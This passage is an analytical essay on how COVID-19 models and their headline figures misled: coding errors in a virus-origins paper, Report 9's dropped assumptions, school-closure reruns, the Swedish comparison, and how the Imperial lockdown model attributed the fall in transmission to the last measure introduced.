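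That defence is accurate, but if the government had published the data and date of each scenario with the slides, outsiders could have objected to the 4,000 figure the same evening. Nine days later, the minister did not know which academics had prepared the charts. When Lord Howard of Rising asked whether Neil Ferguson was one of them, the minister promised to find out.

Lord Lilley told the Lords that the government's errors "all point in the same direction", towards alarm, and he blamed groupthink among sincere people who had become attached to a policy. Lord Bethell, defending his own department, answered that modelling had been right several times when others were too relaxed, for example in September, when it showed the start of a second wave that some people denied. He also said that the six-week projections made throughout October had been remarkably accurate, but he cited no figures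 for this.

The outdated scenario did not by itself invalidate the case for acting. Viscount Ridley argued that three sets of data already showed the second wave in decline, and Lord Bethell replied that the epidemic was still growing, though its doubling time had lengthened. By his figures, daily hospital admissions would have nearly tripled by the end of November if growth had continued at the same pace. Ministers could have presented this serious prospect without the 4,000 figure.

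### One spillover or two

The plainest example of a coding error inflating a published result comes from research on where the virus originated. The result influenced public debate, but no government based an emergency measure on it. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues, *Science*, July 2022) examined the genetic sequences of early cases, which fall into two lineages, A and B. Either one infection from an animal led to the epidemic and the virus split into the two lineages while spreading among people, or the virus crossed into people at least twice, bringing the lineages separately. Two crossings would fit a market full of infected animals and would be harder to explain by a single laboratory accident.

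The researchers simulated outbreaks of both kinds and calculated how often each produced a family tree of viruses like the real one. They summarised the comparison as a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by the probability of the same data under the other:

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{two introductions})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{one introduction})}$$

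A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis. The published value of 60 implied that the observed sequences were 60 times as probable with two crossings into humans as with one. A reader who began with no preference should then have been 98% sure (60/61) that the virus had crossed twice.

Replications revealed three errors in the calculation. A syntax error (a typing mistake in the code) made the program undercount the cases in which a single introduction matched the data. A faulty scaling step inflated the probability for two introductions, and the program also counted some of the two-introduction outcomes twice. An outsider found the syntax error and posted it on a public website for comments on scientific papers. Fixing that error alone cut the Bayes factors by a factor of six, which reduces 60 to about 10. The commenter added that the paper's sensitivity analyses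 also needed redoing, but that outsiders could not do this because the necessary data were unpublished.

Pekar and colleagues corrected all three errors in a 2024 erratum in *Science*, well over a year after the paper appeared, and the Bayes factor dropped to about 4. A reader who started out undecided between one introduction and two should now be 80% sure of two. On a scale that statisticians often use, values between 3 and 20 count as positive evidence and values between 20 and 150 as strong. The corrected result still favored two introductions, but it was near the bottom of the positive range.

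All three errors pushed the result towards the paper's conclusion. That may be chance, since three errors would all fall on the same side one time in four. But Lucas and colleagues describe a habit that makes this pattern more likely. Programmers check their code carefully when a result surprises them, but tend to assume it works when they get the result they expected. Before publication, they therefore fix errors that spoil the expected answer more often than errors that support it. This can happen without dishonesty, and it would also explain some of what Lord Lilley took for groupthink.

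Lucas and colleagues show how small such a mistake can be with a seven-line program in which people keep reinfecting one another with three strains of a disease. One person should be able to infect several others, but by default the programming language's standard function for random picks never picks the same person twice, so each person infects exactly one other. A graph of a single person's infections looks fine. The fault shows up only in a graph of all three strains, whose shares should drift at random but stay perfectly flat. Lucas and colleagues recommend unit tests, which run a small piece of code on a case where the programmer already knows the answer. Such tests, run on a few invented family trees, would have had a good chance of catching the double counting in the origins paper.

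Critics argued in a paper first posted in 2025 that even 4 is too high, because the simulations with one introduction had to meet stricter conditions than the simulations with two. In the same way, a player who may roll any double will succeed six times as often as one who must roll a double six, even with identical dice. When the critics applied the same conditions to both hypotheses, the Bayes factor came out below 0.25, meaning the data were more than four times as probable with a single introduction.

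In *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences* (2025), Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, also finds that the original paper's results favour one introduction once he corrects what he calls a fundamental error in its reasoning. *An Article in Science on Covid Origins Contains a Fundamental Error*, in *Econ Journal Watch*, makes the same argument and concludes that the correction makes the results less compatible with an origin at the market.

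Unlike the three bugs, which anyone can confirm, their objection depends on a judgement about which features of the real family tree a simulation must reproduce, and that choice can change the result. The principle behind the objection is sound, because a Bayes factor is meaningful only if both hypotheses are tested against the same data. If the critics are right about how the paper applied its conditions, the paper loses its main statistical evidence for two introductions. The market would remain a possible source, since an animal there could have infected a single person, and other evidence, such as where the first known patients lived, also points to the market.

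## Stated assumptions that the headline figures left out

A correct figure can mislead when people repeat it without its conditions. The best-known case is the projection of 510,000 deaths in Britain in Imperial's Report 9. It assumed that the government imposed no measures and that, for months, nobody changed their behaviour to avoid infection. Report 9 called this scenario unlikely, but most people who quoted the figure left that out.

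### What Report 9 assumed and found

Ferguson and colleagues based their R0 of 2.4 on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that symptoms appeared 5.1 days after infection, that infected people with symptoms were 50% more infectious than those without, and that two thirds of cases would feel ill enough to isolate within a day if asked. They also assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that half of those who reached critical care would die. They set the number of early infections in Britain so that simulated deaths matched actual deaths up to 14 March.

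They then compared three courses. In the first, nobody did anything. Mitigation slowed the epidemic without bringing R below 1, so the virus still passed through the population, but with a lower peak and with the over-70s partly out of its way. Suppression aimed to bring R below 1 and keep infections low. These are the British results for an R0 of 2.4:

| Course | Measures | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive-care beds |
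|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation | Isolation of the sick, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s, for three to four months | 258,000 | 61,000 |
| Suppression | Isolation and household quarantine throughout; distancing for everyone and closed schools and universities, switched on and off over two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 |

Britain could find about 5,000 intensive-care beds at most, so its hospitals could have coped only with the scenario in the last row. The range in that row reflects different triggers for the closures, from 60 to 400 weekly admissions to intensive care. For the United States, the team projected 2.2 million deaths with no action and 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation. The no-action figures leave out people who would have died because hospitals were full, so in that respect they were too low.

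The suppression row counts deaths over only two years. Most people would still be susceptible at the end of that period, so the toll stays low only if the measures continue or a vaccine arrives. Ferguson and colleagues stated this explicitly and estimated that a vaccine would take 18 months or more.

Report 9 did not simulate a lockdown. Its strictest package, as the team wrote, did not prevent people from going to work. Britain ordered people to stay at home a week after the report, and much of the public has since assumed that the report calculated the effect of that order.

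### How the condition got lost

The results section of Imperial College London's Report 9 opens by assuming the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The introduction calls significant spontaneous changes highly likely even if governments order nothing. The death tolls, including 510,000 for Great Britain, come at the end of the first results paragraph, in a sentence that mentions only "an unmitigated epidemic", and the graphs label the scenario "Do nothing". The summary at the front contains neither the assumption nor the 510,000 figure. Readers who looked up the figure therefore found beside it only the assumption that governments would not act, and not the assumption that people would not change their behaviour on their own.

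Accounts of Report 9's projected deaths tended to keep the assumption that there would be no control measures. CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), an appraisal by Oxford specialists in weighing medical evidence, gave the 510,000 as the toll "in the absence of control measures". City Journal, the magazine of a New York think tank, reported that Britain would suffer 500,000 deaths without social distancing and other mitigation. *Coronavirus may kill 100,000 to 240,000 in US despite actions, officials say* (2020), a news report, described the 2.2 million deaths as what could have happened if the United States had "done nothing". The trade journal Healthcare Purchasing News included no condition in its headline, which announced that the virus was predicted to infect 81% of Americans and kill 2.2 million, although the article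 reproduced the relevant passage from Report 9.

On 26 March, a White House official said that a model could reach high death totals "if you have zero controls and you do nothing", and that every American was already doing something (Washington Times, 2020). On 29 March, however, President Trump told reporters that the toll could have reached 2.2 million without social distancing restrictions, and that holding it to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean "a very good job" (Axios, 2020). In the same briefing, he said that more than 90% of Americans reported staying home as much as possible (White House, 2020). Two days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the coronavirus task force, showed a chart with up to 2.2 million deaths without such measures. KFF Health News carried a Reuters report that the figure had persuaded Trump to drop his plan for reopening the economy.

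By then, leaders were treating a scenario projection as an estimate of what would have happened without their policies. Trump later claimed that his administration had saved about two million lives, and neither the White House nor his campaign replied when PolitiFact asked for evidence. In Britain, Boris Johnson said at the end of April 2020 that the country had avoided an epidemic with a reasonable worst case of 500,000 deaths. Leaders who have imposed unpopular measures benefit from a high estimate of the deaths that would have occurred otherwise, so they have little reason to mention that the scenario was unlikely.

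The subtraction behind such claims needs three death tolls, and speakers usually have two. Call the toll if nobody changes anything D₀, the toll if the government does nothing but people look after themselves D₁, and the toll that actually occurs D₂. Then

$$D_0 - D_2 = (D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2)$$

Report 9 estimated how many people would die if neither governments nor individuals responded to the epidemic. Trump credited official action with the whole reduction from that figure, but people would have taken some precautions without government orders. Nobody had a good estimate of how many would have died with voluntary precautions alone, because that depends on how frightened people would have become, and for how long.

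The final-size equation gives an idea of how much the missing half of the condition could matter. If people's own caution had cut R0 by a quarter throughout the epidemic, from 2.4 to 1.8, 73% of Britain would have caught the virus and 428,000 people would have died at Report 9's fatality rate. If caution had halved R0, 31% would have caught it and 184,000 would have died. In that second case, the epidemic would start again once people relaxed, because at an R0 of 2.4 it shrinks only after 58% of people have had the virus.

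Several writers noticed the omission in 2020. According to Yahoo News, Alan Reynolds, an economist at the Cato Institute, objected that the White House chart made 2.2 million deaths look like the result of not having lockdowns, when the model also assumed that nobody avoided crowded elevators. *5 Key Facts the White House Isn't Saying about Their COVID-19 Projections*, Nurith Aizenman's article on the 31 March briefing, listed five assumptions that officials had not mentioned. An analysis on CNN quoted the "unlikely" clause and concluded that two million Americans were never going to die. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, since the United States had recorded more than a million deaths by mid-2022, even with official measures, private caution and vaccines.

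Critics of lockdowns have also used the figure as a baseline. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) subtracted recorded deaths from half a million to get roughly 300,000 lives potentially saved. At ten years of life each and a cost to the country of £1 trillion, that comes to more than £300,000 per year of life, over ten times what Britain's health service will normally pay for a drug. They describe the half million as a prediction "under minimal mitigation", which is not what Ferguson and colleagues wrote. But they treat the 300,000 as an upper bound, and leaving out the original condition weakens their own case, because if private caution would have prevented many of the deaths anyway, the measures saved fewer people and each year of life cost more.

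### The school closures that raised the death toll

In October 2020 the same thing happened to Report 9's result on school closures, this time on behalf of people who thought the measures too strict. Graeme Ackland's Edinburgh group had at first taken the result for a mistake. In *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) averaged ten runs for each scenario and again found that adding school closures to the mitigation package raised the number of deaths.

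An appendix table in Report 9 already showed that adding school and university closures to the mitigation package raised projected deaths from 258,000 to 363,000. The Edinburgh reruns, which cover the whole UK, showed a similar increase, from 262,000 to 357,000.

In the simulation, closures reduced deaths while the measures were in force but increased them afterwards. During the measures, 75,000 people died in the runs with closures, against 177,000 in the runs without. After all the measures were lifted, 282,000 died in the runs with closures, against 85,000 in the runs without.

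Without school closures, the virus spreads among children and younger adults during the months when people over 70 are distancing. Few of the younger people die, and by the time the over-70s stop distancing, enough people around them are immune that the epidemic is nearly over. With closures, the younger group is still largely susceptible after the three months. Cases rise again among them as soon as schools reopen, and a month later the over-70s stop distancing in the middle of the new wave. Report 9 estimated that an infected person over 80 was 310 times as likely to die as one in their twenties, so the number of deaths depends much more on who catches the virus than on how many do.

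Rice and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that children kept out of school would infect their parents and grandparents at home. Even doubling the simulated contact within households made almost no difference. A review, *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, describes an earlier influenza model in which closing schools could raise deaths by almost 10%, but the cause there was extra contact with older people, which made little difference in CovidSim.

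Closures also lowered peak demand for intensive care, though not always. With an R0 of 2.4, it fell from 61,000 beds to 57,000 under the earliest trigger and from 60,000 to 35,000 under a later one. With an R0 of 2.2 and the earliest trigger, it rose from 50,000 to 83,000, because the first wave was so small that the second, uncontrolled wave had a higher peak than the one the closures had prevented.

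All of this depends on the measures ending after three months (four for the over-70s) and never returning. Matt Keeling, a University of Warwick modeller on SPI-M, the group of modellers advising the government, pointed this out on the day of publication. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9* quotes him calling these "a strange set of scenarios", with a second wave that nobody tries to stop. He did not dispute the paper's science and said it highlighted the condition, but the press release left it out. Mark Woolhouse, also a member of SPI-M, thought the scenario probably unrealistic and warned against reading it as a prediction. Britain was already reimposing restrictions when the paper was published.

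The BMJ, which published the paper, said flatly in its press release that the information given to the government's advisers "showed that school closures would result in more overall covid-19 deaths". The paper's abstract mentions that the extra deaths come in later waves, but not that those waves come because the measures stop. The *Daily Mail* reported that COVID rules might increase deaths.

Readers complained in the journal's online responses to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). The Edinburgh team replied that they had no control over headline writers, and that they had told every interviewer they were not giving policy advice, but no newspaper had printed this. They conceded that the size and speed of the second wave were very sensitive to what happened after the first, but maintained that their finding about schools was robust.

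Report 9's suppression scenarios are evidence against that. In them, adding school closures to isolation, quarantine and general distancing cut projected deaths over two years from 85,000 to 8,700. The same closures in the same model raise deaths by two fifths if the measures end on a fixed date, but cut them by nine tenths if the government brings the measures back when admissions climb. The finding is therefore robust only among policies that end on a fixed date. The reply also asserted that every scenario in Report 9 led to hundreds of thousands of deaths in later waves. The suppression results contradict this, unless one adds the deaths that would follow if the measures ended after two years without a vaccine.

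Rice and colleagues concluded that closing schools and universities would lead to more deaths, but according to a footnote in their manuscript, the input files for this scenario did not close universities. Keeling worried that people would apply the conclusion to the autumn of 2020, when campuses were among the places where infections were spreading fastest.

Report 9 did not advise keeping schools open, though Ackland asked in The BMJ why the government had ignored "this advice". He suggested that scientists had planned for influenza, which spreads readily in schools, and that few politicians would risk deaths now because a model predicted fewer later. Roland Salmon, one of the readers who responded, quoted the report's discussion section, which lists school closure as part of the minimum policy for suppression and calls suppression the only viable strategy.

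A later model suggests that school closures did increase deaths in Britain, but by much less than earlier modelling had suggested. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* simulated 74 countries with the closures they actually had between 2020 and 2022, then again with schools open. In the simulations, closures reduced deaths in most countries, by up to 73% in Thailand. The UK was at the other end of the range, with a median estimate of 7% more deaths. This is still a counterfactual estimate, and different assumptions could easily reverse a 7% difference.

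### Testing a scenario that never happened

Defenders of the projection that 510,000 people would die in Britain say the deaths were avoided because the warning alarmed people and governments into acting. A weather warning that empties a beach prevents drownings in the same way. The argument is right as far as it goes, because a low death toll in a country that acted is no evidence against a projection for a country that did not.

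Report 9's projection of deaths in an unmitigated epidemic assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behavior. Because those conditions did not hold, the actual death toll cannot refute the projection, but this does not show that the projected number was right. The same reasoning would have explained the absence of five million deaths equally well if the report had projected that many, so support for the number has to come from other evidence.

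Researchers could later measure the models' inputs whether or not the scenarios came true. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim best matched British deaths up to June 2020 with an R0 between 3 and 3.5 and an epidemic that had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. If this estimate is right, the true R0 was above the entire range of 2.0 to 2.6 that the Imperial team tested in its March sensitivity analysis. The higher R0 hardly changes the headline figure, since the final-size equation gives 550,000 deaths at an R0 of 3 and 565,000 at 3.5, against 513,000 at 2.4. It makes a large difference to the time available, because under the simple SEIR conversion an R0 of 3 means infections double every three days instead of every four.

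Another check is to run the model with the measures a country actually took and compare the result with what happened. The Edinburgh team did this, and Ackland called the Imperial model "remarkably accurate" as a result. The comparison deserves less weight than that because the team set the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April and then varied R0 until the rest of the curve fitted. They acknowledged that changing other inputs might have fitted it too. A model with a few adjustable numbers can easily match an epidemic that rises, meets restrictions and falls. Even a perfect match would test the model only with strong measures in place, not when people respond on their own. The team fairly added that nobody in early March could have known the better R0.

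The remaining option is to find somewhere that did less.

### Sweden

Sweden kept shops, restaurants and most schools open in the spring of 2020 and relied largely on advice. The Imperial team extended its projections to the whole world in its report of 26 March, ten days after Report 9. According to Wood and colleagues, these projections implied about 35,000 first-wave deaths under a policy like Sweden's, but about 6,000 occurred.

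The Swedish projection is a better test than anything available in Britain, because it was for a policy that resembled the real one. It overestimated deaths nearly sixfold. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, the projected 35,000 deaths would require 3.9 million infections, or 38% of the Swedish population, while the actual 6,000 would require about 670,000, or between 6% and 7%. Antibody tests in Stockholm, the worst-hit region, found antibodies in 7.3% of people in late April, and a later estimate put the figure at about 11% by the end of the wave. So the virus killed roughly the share of infected people that the modellers expected, but they greatly overestimated transmission.

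There are two plausible explanations. Swedes may have cut their contacts by much more than the scenario assumed, in which case the assumption about behaviour was wrong and the model itself may be sound. Or the model may have been wrong about how an epidemic slows. Wood and colleagues stress that people differ greatly in how many others they meet. The most sociable people catch the virus early and become immune early, so an epidemic slows sooner than in a model where people are more alike. CovidSim varied how infectious each person was and where they worked, but Wood and colleagues think epidemic models in general left out most of this variation. They also list seasonal weather and changes in behaviour that no government ordered among the omissions. Sweden had a large second wave the next winter, so immunity among the most sociable people was evidently not enough to hold the virus back. That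 makes changed behaviour, with some help from the summer, the likelier main explanation.

If so, the Swedish result confirms the caveat that the headlines left out, because people changed their habits enough to make a large difference without a stay-at-home order.

The comparison does not support some of the conclusions critics draw from it. Sweden banned large gatherings, moved older pupils to lessons at home and told people with symptoms to stay there, so its epidemic could not test the projection of 510,000 deaths, which assumed no measures. The factor of six also cannot be applied to Britain. Dividing Report 9's 250,000 deaths under mitigation by six gives about 42,000, which is roughly how many people Britain lost in its first wave with a lockdown. Unless the lockdown did nothing, more people would have died under a milder policy. Britain's epidemic was also further along than Sweden's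 by late March, and infections were spreading from its hospitals and care homes.

Ferguson and colleagues described their assumptions about the effect of each measure as largely pessimistic. Such assumptions are sensible for planning hospital beds, but they make the projections for partial measures a poor basis for comparing policies, because pessimism about mild measures makes strict ones look more necessary than they are. Wood and colleagues complain that modellers never checked whether their programs could predict the effect of an intervention, and they call such unchecked predictions "mathematicalized opinions". That criticism is harsh for March 2020, when there was no COVID-19 intervention outside Asia to check against, but it was reasonable by the winter.

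### Who infects the vaccinated?

A smaller case from Canada involved an assumption about what a vaccine does. In 2022, David Fisman of the University of Toronto and two colleagues published a model in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that divided the population into vaccinated and unvaccinated people. They concluded that unvaccinated people contributed disproportionately to vaccinated people's risk of infection. They measured this with ψ, the share of infections in vaccinated people that came from unvaccinated people, divided by the share of contacts that were with unvaccinated people. A value of 1 means a contact with an unvaccinated person is no riskier than any other.

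Their definition can be rewritten in a form that shows what drives it. Let f be the share of a vaccinated person's contacts who are unvaccinated, and let p with a subscript be the share of each group that is infectious at the moment. Then

$$\psi = \frac{p_U}{f\,p_U + (1-f)\,p_V}$$

If a fifth of contacts are unvaccinated, ψ is 2.8 when infection is five times as common among the unvaccinated, 1.5 when it is two thirds more common, and 1 when both groups are equally infected. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the vaccine prevents infection, and is stronger the better the vaccine is assumed to do so. If the vaccine prevented only severe illness, ψ would be 1 even if the vaccine saved many lives.

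The 2022 model optimistically assumed that people protected by the vaccine stayed immune forever, according to *A comparative study of compartmental models for COVID-19 transmission in Ontario, Canada*. The study adds that the modelers took most of their inputs from other papers and did not fit the model to data. That is normal practice for a simple model meant to show a mechanism, but the model was already becoming outdated as a description of Canada when it appeared, because the Omicron variant was infecting large numbers of vaccinated people.

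In response, Fisman, Amoako and colleagues (2024) redid their earlier analysis in *Impact of immune evasion, waning and boosting on dynamics of population mixing*, lowering the vaccine's protection against infection to match Omicron and letting immunity fade. They restated the earlier finding with the condition that it holds "when vaccines prevent infection".

That paper also drew objections, and the journal, *PLOS One*, published a correction in August 2025. Some of the corrections were routine. The text had misdefined ψ, and the publisher had mistakenly left out a statement of competing interests, which included Fisman's work on advisory boards for vaccine makers. A promised sensitivity analysis was also missing. The authors supplied it, and ψ stayed well above 1 for every R0 from 2.5 to 12.

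The serious objection was to the model's assumption that immunity from infection fades faster than immunity from vaccination. A member of the journal's editorial board pointed to evidence for the opposite. In that case, unvaccinated people who had already had the virus might be better protected than vaccinated people, and ψ could fall below 1. In their *Correction*, Fisman, Amoako and colleagues (2025) reran the model with vaccine immunity fading one and a half times as fast as immunity from infection. They reported that the conclusions did not change qualitatively, because vaccinated people also catch the virus and gain the same immunity from it. The editors upheld the paper's results.

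The rerun resolves the objection only within the model. By the formula above, the finding depends on whether infection really was more common among unvaccinated Canadians after Omicron had spread through both groups, and only surveys of who was infected could establish that.

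## The estimate that lockdowns saved three million lives in Europe

The finding about unvaccinated Canadians followed almost directly from an assumption. Critics made the same complaint about a far more influential paper, which Seth Flaxman, Swapnil Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London published in *Nature* on 8 June 2020. They studied deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May and estimated that interventions had averted about 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81% (range 75% to 87%).

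When people repeated the two results, they often merged them into the claim that lockdowns had saved three million lives. Readers opened the paper 250,000 times within weeks, according to *The coronavirus response*, an article critical of the models' influence. The Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. That is more than 1% of Belgians, so the argument holds only if nearly everyone would have caught the virus without the policy.

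### From deaths back to infections

The team started from deaths because case counts depended on who got tested. Samir Bhatt, the senior researcher on the project, later explained this in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. South Korea tested widely from the beginning, while Britain in March 2020 tested only suspected cases in hospital, so British case counts mostly followed admissions.

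Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, had set out the equations in April for a version covering 14 countries. The first equation links deaths to earlier infections:

$$d_t = \text{IFR} \times \sum_{\tau<t} c_\tau \, \pi_{t-\tau}$$

Here d is the expected number of deaths on day t, IFR is the infection fatality rate, c is the number of new infections on an earlier day τ, and π is the probability that a fatal infection causes death after t − τ days. The delay averages about 23 days, with 5.1 days from infection to first symptoms and 17.8 from symptoms to death. Its standard deviation is about nine days. Deaths among people infected on the same day are therefore spread over several weeks, and a sudden drop in infections causes only a gradual change in daily deaths.

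The second equation produces each day's infections from those before it:

$$c_t = S_t \, R_t \sum_{\tau<t} c_\tau \, g_{t-\tau}$$

S is the share of the population still susceptible, R is the reproduction number that day, and g is the distribution of the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause, which averages 6.5 days. Given a few initial infections and a value of R for every day, the two equations produce a curve of deaths. The computer tries many combinations of these inputs and gives more weight to those whose curves are closer to the recorded deaths.

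### An R that moves only on set dates

The critics' main objection concerns how the model lets R change:

$$R_t = R_0 \exp\Big(-\sum_k \alpha_k I_{k,t} - \beta_m I^{*}_t\Big)$$

Each I changes from 0 to 1 on the day a government introduces a measure, such as closing schools, banning public events or ordering a lockdown. Each α is the strength of one measure and is the same in every country. A lockdown with an α of 1.66 multiplies R by e^(−1.66), or 0.19, a cut of 81%. The last term, β, is an extra effect that differs between countries. In April the team attached it to lockdown, but in the *Nature* version they attached it to whichever measure a country had introduced last.

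In the model, R cannot change between the dates of interventions, apart from the small effect of people becoming immune. Flaxman and colleagues stated this assumption in April, writing that changes in R were an immediate response to interventions "rather than broader gradual changes in behaviour". So if people stayed at home because of the news from Italy, or employers sent staff home before any order, the model had to attribute the resulting fall in R to a government measure.

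Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a commentary on the paper, objected that R falls anyway as fewer people remain susceptible. This is true, but the effect was small. If 7% of a population has been infected, as in Sweden after the first wave, R falls by 7% when everyone mixes alike, and the April equations already included that factor. To allow for differences between people, which they say most models neglect, Wood and colleagues replace S, the susceptible fraction, with S^λ, and cite an estimate of 2.9 for λ in England and Scotland. With that value, 7% infected lowers R by 19%, which is still far less than 80%. The value of λ is also uncertain. Whitehouse, Rimella and Whiteley (2025), in *Contribution to the Discussion of 'Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, agree that ignoring differences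 between people gives wrong answers, but warn that these differences are hard to estimate, particularly when different settings produce the same totals.

The model also needs a prior, which sets how likely each strength is before anyone looks at the data. Flaxman and colleagues chose a prior under which a single measure had a 48% chance of not reducing R at all. They described this as a neutral belief that a measure might equally raise or lower R, but under the published formula a measure could raise R by at most 0.8%. It had about a 55% chance of lowering R by less than 1% or not at all, and only a 7% chance of lowering R by more than half. The prior therefore made one strong measure among several useless ones much more likely than several moderate ones, before any data on deaths were included.

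Within two weeks of publication, Lewis (2020), an independent researcher, posted a critique of the paper. He found that the relative strengths of the measures changed considerably when he used a prior that did not push most of them towards zero, and also changed when he phased in two of the measures over a few days. He concluded that the paper gave no information about how much interventions had contributed to the fall in R. He was right that the paper could not show whether interventions had caused the fall, because the model would have attributed nearly all of the fall to them whatever the cause.

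### What the 3.1 million counts

The figure of 3.1 million depends very little on the 81%. The team calculated the figure by running the model again with R held at its starting value, as if no government had acted and nobody had changed their habits, and subtracting the deaths in the fitted model from the total.

The final-size equation roughly reproduces the estimate. About 370 million people live in the 11 countries. With an R0 of 3.5, 97% of them would catch the virus, and at a fatality rate of 0.9% about 3.2 million would die. Subtracting the roughly 130,000 deaths recorded by 4 May leaves about 3.1 million. The estimate is therefore close to Report 9's no-action scenario applied to a larger population with a higher R0. It would have been much the same if the model had attributed the whole reduction in transmission to school closures instead of lockdown.

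So the figure has the same weakness as President Trump's claim to have saved two million lives. The *Nature* paper acknowledged this in its text, where the team called the run without interventions illustrative and wrote that it would overestimate deaths because R would have fallen somewhat even without government action. They also noted that they had not allowed for extra deaths in overwhelmed hospitals, an omission that would lower the estimate. But the paper described the 3.1 million deaths as averted "due to interventions", and its abstract concluded that major interventions, lockdowns in particular, had greatly reduced transmission. Someone who read only the abstract would not have learned that the model could not represent voluntary caution.

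### Why the last measure gets the credit

Suppose people in some country grow steadily more careful, so R falls in a straight line from 3.0 on day 0 to 0.6 on day 20, then stays there. The government issues advice on day 0, bans events on day 5 and orders a lockdown on day 10, but none of these measures has any effect, because people would have done the same without them.

A model with a step-shaped R has to describe this slope with three flat levels. If each level is simply the average of the true R over the period it covers, up to day 50, the results are:

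| Measure | Day | Level of R afterwards | Cut credited to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Ban on events | 5 | 2.1 | 22% |
| Lockdown | 10 | 0.75 | 64% |

The model attributes most of the fall in R to lockdown, although lockdown did nothing. R cannot change after day 10 in the model, so the last step has to account for everything that happens later. The last level of R also covers the longest stretch of data, so the model has to fit it closely, whereas the first two levels last only five days each.

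Other features of the real model also push its estimates towards the last step. Because the delay from infection to death varies, a fall in R on day 5 is hard to distinguish from one on day 10. If the model keeps R high for five days too long, it can still fit the deaths about equally well by starting the epidemic with fewer infections, a number it also estimates. The prior then tips the result towards one strong measure. In this example, that would attribute some or all of the 10% and 22% cuts to lockdown as well, for a total of up to 75%.

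Having data from 11 countries doesn't help much to isolate the effect of lockdown, because most of them introduced it last, within days of the other measures. Wood and colleagues point out that this order is almost inevitable, because governments tell people to stay at home only when all milder measures seem to have failed. At that point cases and deaths are still rising even if infections have already begun to fall, since both lag infections. Country after country would therefore show a rise, a lockdown and then a fall, whether or not lockdown caused the fall.

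### Sweden's ban on public events

Sweden had no lockdown, but R still fell below 1 there. This should have been a problem for a model that attributed nearly all of the fall in R to lockdown and assumed that each measure had the same effect in every country.

The country-specific term allowed the model to fit Sweden. It applied to a country's last measure, which for Sweden in the *Nature* version was a ban on public events. The fitted model had the ban cutting R by 71% in Sweden (range 59% to 81%), but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries. To produce the Swedish figure, the extra term had to cut R by about 70%, while its effect in the other countries ranged from a 24% cut to an 18% rise.

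A mainly Swedish group of engineers, statisticians and medical researchers pointed this out in a comment in *Nature* later in 2020. They reran the original code with the extra term removed, and the curve no longer fitted Sweden's deaths. Then they put the term back and changed which measure counted as Sweden's last. Each time, the model attributed most of the effect to whichever measure came last.

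A reasonable modeller might have made these changes. Moving only older pupils and university students to online teaching may or may not count as closing schools. Sweden also banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March. Early versions of the Imperial model used the first date and later ones the second, which altered the order of the Swedish measures. The group also found that the code for one of the paper's figures dated Spain's self-isolation rule to 17 March, while the released code had 14 March. The three-day difference matters because the model can change R only on the dates in its input file.

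They concluded that the strength of individual measures, including lockdown, could not be estimated reliably from these deaths, because quite different values explained the data about equally well. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. They did not doubt that the measures together had reduced the spread. They also granted that the *Nature* paper had described the other measures' separate effects as unidentifiable because governments had introduced them so close together. But the same sentence in the paper made an exception for lockdown. The Swedish result is strong evidence against that exception, because it is very unlikely that banning events worked as well as a lockdown only in the one country that never locked down.

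Flaxman and colleagues seem to have seen part of the difficulty. In the April description, they wrote that lockdown was the only measure whose effect the model could identify, and gave this as their reason for letting its strength vary by country. A large estimate with a narrow range does not by itself show that the model identified the effect, because the range is narrow only if the assumptions about timing and shared strength hold.

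### Letting R move

Another way to test the result is to keep the same death data and change the rule for R. The Imperial team's own model for US states tied R to how much people moved around instead of to the dates of measures. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, applied both Imperial models, and a third that combined them, to 14 European countries over two periods.

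In the model based on dates, lockdown was again the most effective measure in the original 11 countries. The model based on movement showed little or no benefit from lockdown, because R was typically already very low when lockdown began. The combined model showed a benefit from banning public events but no consistent effect of lockdown. By standard measures, the movement model fit the deaths better than the other two.

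Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were grossly exaggerated. Their results show convincingly that the 81% estimate depends on the choice of model, but not that the true effect was near zero. Lockdowns work by reducing movement, so in a model that includes both movement and lockdown, the estimated effect of lockdown covers only the part that doesn't come from reduced movement. That part may well be small even if the order kept millions at home.

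Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, went further and removed the steps. He rebuilt the Imperial model for England and let R follow a smooth curve, called a spline, that could bend at any time. Infections then peaked before the first full day of lockdown, 24 March 2020, whereas in the original model they surged until the day before it. In slides from 2025, Wood and colleagues add that the original model counted deaths by the day they were reported, and that using the actual day of death also moved the peak ahead of lockdown.

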